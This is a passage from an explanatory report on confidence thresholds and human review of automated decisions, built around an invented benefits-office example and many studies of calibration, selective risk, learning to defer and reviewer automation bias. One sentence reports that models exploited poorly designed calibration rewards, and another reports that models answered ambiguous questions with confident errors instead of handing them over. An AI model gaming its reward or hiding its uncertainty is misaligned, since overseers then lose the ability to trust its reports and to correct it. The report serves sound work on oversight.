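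According to *V-ECE* (2026), the binned estimate of ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins and tends to come out too high. Even without bins, the exact ECE can jump after a tiny change in the scores. Suppose 100 claims all score 0.900 and 90 of them are right, so the ECE is zero. If the 90 correct claims move to 0.901 and the other 10 to 0.899, the ECE rises to about 0.18, because accuracy is now 100% at the higher score and 0% at the lower one.

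Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that nobody can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. They propose rankECE, which compares cases with neighbouring scores, and find that it approximates ECE better than bins do. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) instead measures miscalibration by how much it harms decisions based on the scores. This measure is closer to what the benefits office needs to know, and it can be estimated from a small sample.

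Perfect calibration does not guarantee a useful threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always predicts the base rate. If the office's model is right on 95% of claims and scores every claim 0.95, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its good proposals from its bad ones. The Brier score penalizes this lack of separation. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. The constant model gets 0.0475, whereas a model that scored every correct proposal 1 and every wrong one 0 would get 0.

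### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Teams usually correct poor calibration after training by adjusting the model's confidence scores. Isotonic regression fits a curve that converts each original score to a corrected one and never falls as the original score rises. It might change a score of 0.94 to 0.88, for example. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes all its predictions more confident or all of them less confident.

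These conversions correct what a score means but mostly keep the cases in the same order. If the order stays the same and the office automates the 92% of claims with the highest scores, it automates the same claims and makes the same mistakes as before recalibration. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show this in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* with three neural networks that sort photos into 100 categories. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap between each network and an ideal one that would accept all its correct answers before any wrong one. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging changes the order.

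Histogram binning, another common repair, can make matters worse. It gives every case in a bin the same score, so the scores no longer separate the safer cases in that bin from the riskier ones.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: some cases are ambiguous even with perfect knowledge, the model may be too weak for the task, it may rank its own answers badly, the sample used to set the threshold may be too small, and training may be incomplete or new cases may differ from old ones. Only the ambiguity can't be fixed. Recalibration is therefore worth doing before a benefits office applies the cost rule, but if its queue is full of correct proposals, the office needs a better score or a better model.

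### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks cases well, selective risk too. The table continues the invented example, with 10,000 claims a day, a calibrated model and no triggers other than the score. The costs include reviews and all wrong decisions, whether the model or an officer made them.

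| Threshold | Automatic claims | Wrong automatic decisions | Reviewed claims | Daily cost if officers err 4% of the time | Daily cost if officers err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,000 (70%) | 42 (0.6%) | 3,000 | €111,000 | €351,000 |
| 0.94 | 9,200 (92%) | 138 (1.5%) | 800 | €93,000 | €157,000 |
| 0.78 | 9,800 (98%) | 210 (2.1%) | 200 | €111,000 | €127,000 |

At the threshold of 0.94, coverage is 92% and selective risk is 1.5%. That leaves 138 wrong decisions a day, or 34,500 over 250 working days, that no officer sees unless a claimant appeals or another trigger catches them.

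The 1.5% selective risk is an average over all automatic decisions. A claim that scores exactly 0.94, the threshold, has a 6% chance of being wrong, but many claims score near 1.00 and pull the average down. With this threshold, automatic decisions are therefore 98.5% accurate overall, not 94%.

Raising the threshold to 0.98 would avoid 96 of those 138 mistakes, but officers would review 2,200 more claims a day and, at an error rate of 4%, get 88 of them wrong. The office would pay €22,000 a day to prevent a net eight mistakes. If officers err 20% of the time, 0.78 is the cheapest of the three thresholds, but the office makes 250 wrong decisions a day, compared with 170 at 0.94 when officers err 4% of the time.

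Comparing two systems requires both coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first may be more accurate only because it answers fewer questions, and the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures selective risk at the same coverage, or plots the whole curve of risk against coverage for each system.

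### From a good record to a guarantee

The office would estimate numbers like these from past claims. These estimates can be too favourable because a threshold may do well on a sample partly by luck, and a team that tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick a lucky one.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a way to correct for this. The team chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing it. It then takes a sample of cases with known answers that it did not use for training, sorts them by score and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose n cases lie above that threshold and the model got k of them wrong. The method finds the error rate b that solves

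P(at most k errors in n cases, if the true error rate is b) = δ

b is a cautious upper limit on the selective risk. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the search range. The method divides δ among the thresholds it tries so that repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee.

For a single threshold chosen in advance, with δ = 5%, 10 errors in 1,000 automatic claims give an upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate. The office therefore could not promise an error rate of at most 1.5%, even though it observed 1%. With no errors, it would need 199 automatic claims in its sample to make that promise.

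Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image recognition with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, they set a target of 1% error. The network then answered for 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with the network answering for almost 60% of images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

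The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, though a poor ranking reduces coverage. The sample and the future cases must come independently from the same source. If the government changes the income limits in April, a guarantee based on March's claims no longer applies. The known answers also have to be right. If the office uses officers' past decisions as the answers, the guarantee is of agreement with the officers, including their mistakes.

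### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a setting so that the expected loss on the next case is at most a target α. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case.

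Selective risk fails the second condition because it can increase when the threshold rises. Suppose the office decides 100 claims automatically and gets two wrong, an error rate of 2%. It then raises the threshold and holds 20 of those claims, all of which had been decided correctly. Two of the remaining 80 are still wrong, so the error rate rises to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity their method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

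The office can get around this by controlling a different quantity, the share of all claims that are both automatic and wrong. Holding another claim can only lower that share or leave it unchanged. With n sample claims, of which k are automatic and wrong at a given threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the same holds for every higher one. For 1,000 sample claims and a target of 1.5%, k can be at most 14. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next claim goes wrong.

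*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to selective risk itself, but with a looser guarantee. The added slack depends on how far removing one case from the sample moves the chosen threshold. With 1,000 sample claims and a target of 1.5%, the guarantee loosens to about 1.9% if the worst such removal moves the threshold past two claims on average. Scores that rank errors well keep the threshold stable, which keeps the slack small.

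The conformal guarantee is an average over both the next case and the sample used to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%. A benefits office sets one threshold from one sample, so it is probably better served by Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, which limits the chance that this particular threshold will miss the error target.

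### Thresholds for language models

A language model that writes free text doesn't automatically produce a single score for whether its answer is correct. Teams can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, sample several answers and measure how closely they agree in meaning, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. Once there is a score, the same statistical methods apply. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate to choose the threshold, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

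The alternative to a threshold is to train the model to say when it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues compared thresholding with one such method, TruthRL, on three language models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL rewards the model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. When both approaches answered the same share of questions, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model with a threshold. The researchers then measured how much of this advantage came from better answers and how much from better choices about which answers to withhold. With a good confidence score, thresholding chose which answers to withhold just as well as TruthRL did. On average, about 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, against 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

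They therefore trained a model only to answer correctly, then added a threshold. At matched coverage, its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points below those of two other methods that train a model to abstain. It did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

For human oversight, the more important result may be that an external threshold stays adjustable. A deployer can change it when reviewers are scarce or mistakes become more harmful, whereas training a model to abstain largely fixes how often it answers. But the training for accuracy often weakened the model's confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the score to the new model. A provider that updates its model should expect to recalibrate the score and reset the threshold.

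Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested thresholds on AI agents that audit medical records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agents each judged 750 cases and stated their confidence as a percentage. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases, froze it and tested it on the other half. They calculated the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together:

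reliability = coverage × accuracy of automatic cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

To qualify, an agent had to reach 76% reliability, with a statistical margin to allow for luck. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Neither agent's confidence separated them very well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence 60% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Sonnet 5, counting ties as half. Across all sixteen agents, this figure ranged from 56% to 71%, where 50% is chance.

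Another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. None met the researchers' criterion except the one that sent every case to a person.

No clinician reviewed any of the escalated cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which alone made any reliability above 90% unreachable. They recommend reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still qualify. The benefits office can do the same. If it wants at most 200 wrong decisions a day and 138 of them are automatic, its officers can get at most 62 of their 800 claims wrong, an error rate of 7.75%. The office can then check whether its officers stay within that rate.

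### Putting the reviewer into the model

The cost rule uses one error rate for all reviews, but officers may be excellent at some claims and poor at others. Learning-to-defer methods account for this. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of software that detects skin cancer. Its confidence is low on melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary threshold would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the software should decide. Madras and colleagues show that learning to defer reduces to an ordinary threshold when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

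Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule looks like when only errors count: defer if the model's probability of being right is no higher than this expert's probability of being right on this case. Adding the price of a review gives the same formula as before, except that h now depends on the claim x:

threshold for claim x = 1 − h(x) − r/L

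If officers get 2% of ordinary wage-earners' claims wrong, the threshold for those claims is 0.96. If they get 15% of self-employed people's claims wrong, the threshold for that group is 0.83. These thresholds make sense on cost grounds, but they make the claims officers find hardest less likely to reach them. An office might do better to send those claims to someone who understands business accounts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers this situation, with several experts who each have a known fee and an expected cost of errors. The best router sends each case to the expert with the lowest total of the two. Suppose an ordinary officer charges €10 and gets a difficult claim wrong 20% of the time, while a specialist charges €40 and gets it wrong 5% of the time. The expected costs are €110 and €65, so the claim should go to the specialist.

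Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the router together. In their example, a simple model has to handle two groups of cases, and the human expert is perfect on the larger one. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, whereas joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the model to the smaller one. Their method adds "defer" as one more answer the model can give and trains it on records of the expert's decisions. A deployer that buys a finished model can't train the two together, but it can still train a router on top, a two-stage version that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also analyses.

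Learning to defer needs many cases with both the reviewer's decision and an independently established right answer, and few organisations have such data. Madras and colleagues simulated their reviewers because real decision data was hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag relied partly on simulated experts. Reviewers' performance can also change. An officer who receives only difficult claims all day may perform worse than the records suggest.

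### Averages, groups and single claims

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the overall selective risk is 1.5%. Suppose 300 of the 9,200 automatic claims come from self-employed people and 36 of those are wrong, an error rate of 12%. The other 8,900 contain 102 mistakes, or 1.1%. The total is still 138 mistakes, so a guarantee of 1.5% on average would hold. The scores could even be calibrated overall, if they are too high for self-employed people and slightly too low for everyone else.

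Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that scores be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result that suggests a practical test. The office trains a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. If the second model does this better than the first model's own scores, those scores are off for some kinds of claims, and the second model can help find them. If it does no better, the scores may still be off in ways the second model is too weak to detect.

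The office can also set a threshold for each group and seek a separate guarantee for each. Angelopoulos uses the extended conformal theory to correct predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Each separate guarantee requires enough data from its group. To promise an error rate of at most 1.5% for self-employed claimants, with δ = 5%, the office needs at least 199 of their automatic claims in its sample, and more if any are wrong. If it has only twelve claims from families on houseboats and the model got all twelve right, the upper limit on the error rate is 22%. For groups this small, sending every claim to an officer makes more sense than looking for a threshold.

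None of these methods gives a guarantee for a single claim. Chatrath and colleagues describe qualification as a statistical statement about the whole system, not a property of any one case. If the model refuses a woman's claim with a confidence score of 0.97, the office can tell her how often its automatic decisions are wrong, but someone has to read her claim to find out whether this one is.

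## Which errors does a confidence score miss?

With its threshold at 0.94, the benefits office holds 800 claims a day for its officers and decides the other 9,200 automatically, 138 of them wrongly. Suppose the model's proposal is also wrong on 150 of the held claims. The model then makes 288 mistakes a day, and the threshold sends 52% of them to a person, a share called the escalation recall. Escalation recall can be low even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, as they are here, because an error rate of 1.5% over 9,200 claims produces nearly as many mistakes as an error rate of 19% over 800.

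Mistakes with high confidence scores often share a cause, so the 138 mistakes can affect the same kinds of claimants every day. If they affected claimants at random, the office might accept them for the sake of quick decisions.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

A model's confidence is high when a case closely resembles training cases that nearly all had the same answer, but the resemblance can mislead. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

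*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured how confident language models are when they are wrong. One flagship model from each of six companies searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. The grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, for example because they gave a date in another format. Under a provisional regrading, the share falls to about half, so a threshold of 80 would still let about half of the errors through.

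Teams check calibration on past cases, so the result may not hold for new kinds of case. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The European Data Protection Supervisor discusses the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and points to conditions that were rare in the system's training data.

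*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a language model's confidence score, based on repeated answers, had an expected calibration error of 18 percentage points on questions like those in the training data and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training aimed at calibration cut these errors to 10 and 18, which left the model about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before the training.

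Some unfamiliar cases look ordinary. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. A model that reads only a later clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks has no sign that the word has a narrower meaning than usual. Wu and Xiao tested models on questions about an invented business vocabulary without giving them the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 15% for words with their usual meaning. The error rates for OpenAI's GPT-6-astra were 37% and 4%.

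### Groups for whom the score works less well

Jones and colleagues' main finding is that raising the threshold on five collections of photos, X-rays and text made the automatic decisions more accurate on average, but accuracy for the group that the model served worst rose less than for the others or even fell. In a task on judging whether one sentence follows from another, raising the threshold until the model answered only half of the cases increased accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a task on recognising hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose.

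For example, suppose the model judges 100 claims from seasonal workers and gets 60 right. If 30 of the right proposals and 30 of the wrong ones score at least 0.94, the threshold holds back 30 right proposals and only 10 wrong ones. Accuracy among the automatic decisions is then 50%, down from 60% with no threshold. Jones and colleagues found that the worst-served groups had disproportionately many confident errors.

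Later work mostly supports the warning. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a model's uncertain predictions tend to be concentrated in under-represented groups, and withholding them can widen existing disparities. At the benefits office, people in those groups would wait longer for a decision. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve.

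The effect is not universal, though. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) covers software that predicts how students will do on their next questions and abstains on about a fifth of the predictions. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender group but rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The researchers do not consider this unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain. Equal abstention rates would still offer only limited reassurance, since the remaining automatic predictions can be worse for one group than for another.

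### Wrong targets and harms outside the score

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to match whatever the training data counted as correct. If benefits officers spent ten years wrongly refusing people who care for a disabled relative, a model trained on those decisions learns to refuse carers with high confidence. A calibration check against the same records will miss the error, because the records count those refusals as correct.

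In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately, as the EDPS recounts. A confidence score could only have measured how well a grade fitted the pattern Ofqual had chosen, so it would not have helped a gifted student at a school with weak results.

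The target can be wrong even when the people who label the data agree. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters judged language models' answers and agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample. But both had marked all 19 requests for clarification in the sample as wrong answers, although the study's rules counted such requests as abstentions. The researchers later changed 247 labels across the whole study.

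Other harms do not depend on whether the output is correct. A refusal may be right on the facts and still unlawful because data-protection law required a person to take part in the decision. An action may also be irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a claimant's documents.

Raising L, the cost of a wrong decision, in the cost rule doesn't solve this. The threshold, 1 − h − r/L, rises towards 1 − h, the officers' own accuracy, but never exceeds it. If officers get 4% of claims wrong, a proposal that scores 0.97 goes through automatically even if a mistake would cost a million euros. The rule assumes that the officer's decision replaces the model's, so an officer who is wrong 4% of the time looks worse than a model that is wrong 3% of the time. For an irreversible action, the office could instead require the model and an officer to reach the same conclusion separately. If their mistakes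 were independent, both would wrongly favour the action in only 0.12% of such cases (3% × 4%). The office would have to apply this safeguard by type of action, because the score will not trigger it.

### Scores for language models

A team that uses a language model must first choose how to get a confidence score. The usual measure for comparing scoring methods is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

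One option is to use the model's token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign each token a probability. A common score for an answer of T tokens is the geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The root stops long answers from scoring lower merely for being long. Commercial providers often don't reveal token probabilities, which also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and calculated the score after different prompts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, enough to reverse which looked better on average, token probability or stated confidence. A developer who rewords a prompt may therefore need a new threshold.

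A team can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which can't be answered without having been in a particular place. Someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, about the same as the one human tester. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored 0.37.

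In Sánchez's tests with only relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90, averaging 98.5, but only 83% were right. A threshold of 90 would have sent none of its mistakes to a person. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or more and 65% of those it scored in the eighties, so the same threshold would have sent some of its mistakes to a person. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy on answers scored at 90 or more fell to 89%, while its average confidence in them barely changed.

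Models from the same company can also be calibrated differently on another task. In the proof exercises of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.008 at its highest confidence level, compared with 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. In a test of AI agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a much smaller model on the same 300 questions but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). Both became overconfident late in a task, when a monitor would need to decide whether to step in.

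A confidence score based on agreement across repeated samples misses errors that a model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller check on newer models, the error rate at that level of agreement was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of GPT-4.1's agreement came from the layout of the questions, since it tended to avoid option D whatever D contained.

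Models from different companies also share mistakes. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, when chance would predict about five. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 78% of GPT-6-astra's errors on their questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the figure would be 29%. So even if the benefits office bought its second model from a different company, the two models' mistakes would not be independent.

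*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly with near certainty. In 68% of cases, the model kept giving the same false answer. The paper also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The table compares the AUROC results.

| Score | Models and questions | AUROC | Measured by |
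|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Five open models, general-knowledge and exam questions | 0.57 after the bare question, 0.76 after the original prompt | Kim and Kang |
| Stated confidence | Same models and questions | 0.70 | Kim and Kang |
| Stated confidence | DeepSeek V4 Flash, definitions withheld | 0.62 overall, 0.46 on redefined common words | Wu and Xiao |
| Agreement across ten samples | Same model and questions | 0.62 overall, 0.56 on redefined common words | Wu and Xiao |
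| Semantic entropy | Open models, factual questions | 0.78 before instruction tuning, 0.51 after | Huang and colleagues |
| Unprompted hedging, such as "I think" | Five open-weight models, factual questions | 0.56 | Sadi and colleagues |

The studies used different questions, so only figures from the same study are comparable. In Kim and Kang's study, token probability is the best score if the team reads it after the right prompt. Ding directly compared agreement, stated confidence and a token-based score on 50 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, but the sample was too small to show which was best.

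A confidence score is less informative when the model lacks information it needs, which is when a threshold matters most. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, on questions about real contracts. The AUROC was 0.64 without the contract's definitions and 0.87 with short explanations drawn from them.

Deployers will rarely find calibration results in a provider's documents. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such results in any of them.

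### What training does to confidence

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which often damages calibration. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, these confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768, while wrong answers overall rose by only 14%. The chat format explains part of the increase, but in a related test without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. These models are fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Fable 5's results suggest that a fully trained model can still be fairly well calibrated.

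One cause is that preference training widens the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, and nothing stops the gap from growing when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if it rewards the model only for correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made Qwen3-8B better at mathematics but raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.31 to 0.36. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

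Developers can also train for calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward, so that a model loses less for a wrong answer if it stated low confidence. This substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited poorly designed rewards and became less accurate on harder questions than models trained for accuracy alone. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could widen the gap between answers. This cut confident errors in one model by up to 35%, a modest gain compared with a tenfold increase.

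### Do systems hand over control in unusual situations?

One flawed assumption the EDPS lists is that automated systems will transfer control to a person when a case is atypical. It says that systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a service within the UK's National Health Service offered to patients. In 2018 England's healthcare regulator raised concerns that the tool had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

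Sadi and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by removing the detail that each of 142 factual questions depended on. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Asking which chief was meant would be a sensible form of handover. The five models asked for clarification or declined in only 34% of cases. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong. Only 6% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed.

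Some of the newest models decline to answer far more often. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and lets models decline questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it doesn't get right. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can achieve one by declining almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

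When the model abstains, the benefits office's software also has to recognise the abstention, stop the decision letter and put the claim in an officer's queue. The EDPS recommends building in such checks. For instance, a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. That check works even if the model is confident, but it covers only conflicts that somebody anticipated.

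### Engineering replies and their limits

Detectors for unfamiliar input can catch the houseboat family and the new claim form, but unfamiliarity predicts errors poorly when an ordinary word has a special meaning. In Wu and Xiao's tests, invented words were the rarest, yet DeepSeek V4 Flash made fewer mistakes on them (25%) than on redefined common words (44%). A detector that looked for rare words would have escalated the wrong questions. Supplying the missing definition worked much better, raising the model's accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%, but it fixed only about half of the errors on real contracts.

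Rules that ignore confidence, such as the hold on refusals to households facing eviction, are the natural choice when the stakes are high or an action can't be undone. They also still work when a model update shifts the scores. But someone has to foresee the danger and describe it in terms the software can check.

Group-specific thresholds can help if the score ranks cases well within each group but the same score means different things for different groups. If a group's most confident decisions are the least accurate, as in the hair-colour task, a stricter threshold makes the automatic decisions worse. When Jones and colleagues retrained their models to be about equally accurate for every group, raising the threshold improved accuracy for all of them. Both remedies require data on group membership, and the office may not record a claimant's ethnicity or disability. *Towards Provably Fair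 Machine Learning* (2026) also points out that a fix for broad groups can leave disparities between smaller subgroups.

Of these replies, only a random audit of confident cases estimates what the triggers miss without relying on another trigger. Suppose the office picks 200 of the day's 9,200 automatic claims at random and finds three wrong decisions. At that 1.5% error rate, about 138 of the 9,200 would be wrong. The held claims include another 150 wrong proposals, so the estimated escalation recall is 150 of 288, or 52%.

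The estimate is rough, because three mistakes in 200 are compatible with a true error rate between about 0.3% and 4%. (The section "How can a team test that oversight works?" covers sample sizes.) Small groups need extra attention, because a random sample of 200 would include only six or seven of the 300 self-employed claimants. The office can deliberately sample more of them, provided it still picks at random within the group and weights the results to match the group's real share.

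An audit is mainly useful for showing the office where to add a rule, retrain the model or move a threshold. Officers should decide the sampled claims before they see the model's proposal, or they may simply approve it. They also need to check the claims against the law rather than past practice, because an officer who learned the same mistaken rule about carers as the model will record a wrong refusal as correct.

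## Do reviewers catch the errors they are sent?

At a threshold of 0.94, the benefits office sends its officers 800 claims a day, and the model's proposal is wrong on 150 of them. Officers can confirm a wrong proposal or overturn a right one. If they catch a share c of the wrong proposals and overturn a share o of the right ones, the number of wrong decisions leaving the queue is

150 × (1 − c) + 650 × o

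The cost rule used an assumed officer error rate of 4%, or 32 of the 800 claims. Officers would meet that rate if, for example, they missed 15 of the model's 150 wrong proposals and overturned 17 right ones, which means catching 90% of its mistakes. A limit of 200 wrong decisions a day is easier to meet, but officers would still have to catch at least 88 of the 150, or 59%, even if they never overturned a right proposal. In several experiments, people who saw a wrong AI output did worse than that.

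### What a wrong suggestion does

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, Radiology, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

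These drops are probably larger than a working clinic would see. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the suggestions were simulated. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the study also did not compare these results with those of radiologists working alone, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway.

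A smaller eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did include that comparison. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Among the cancers that the tool missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the tool. Readers also looked at these images slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But the tool's false alarms did not mislead them. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

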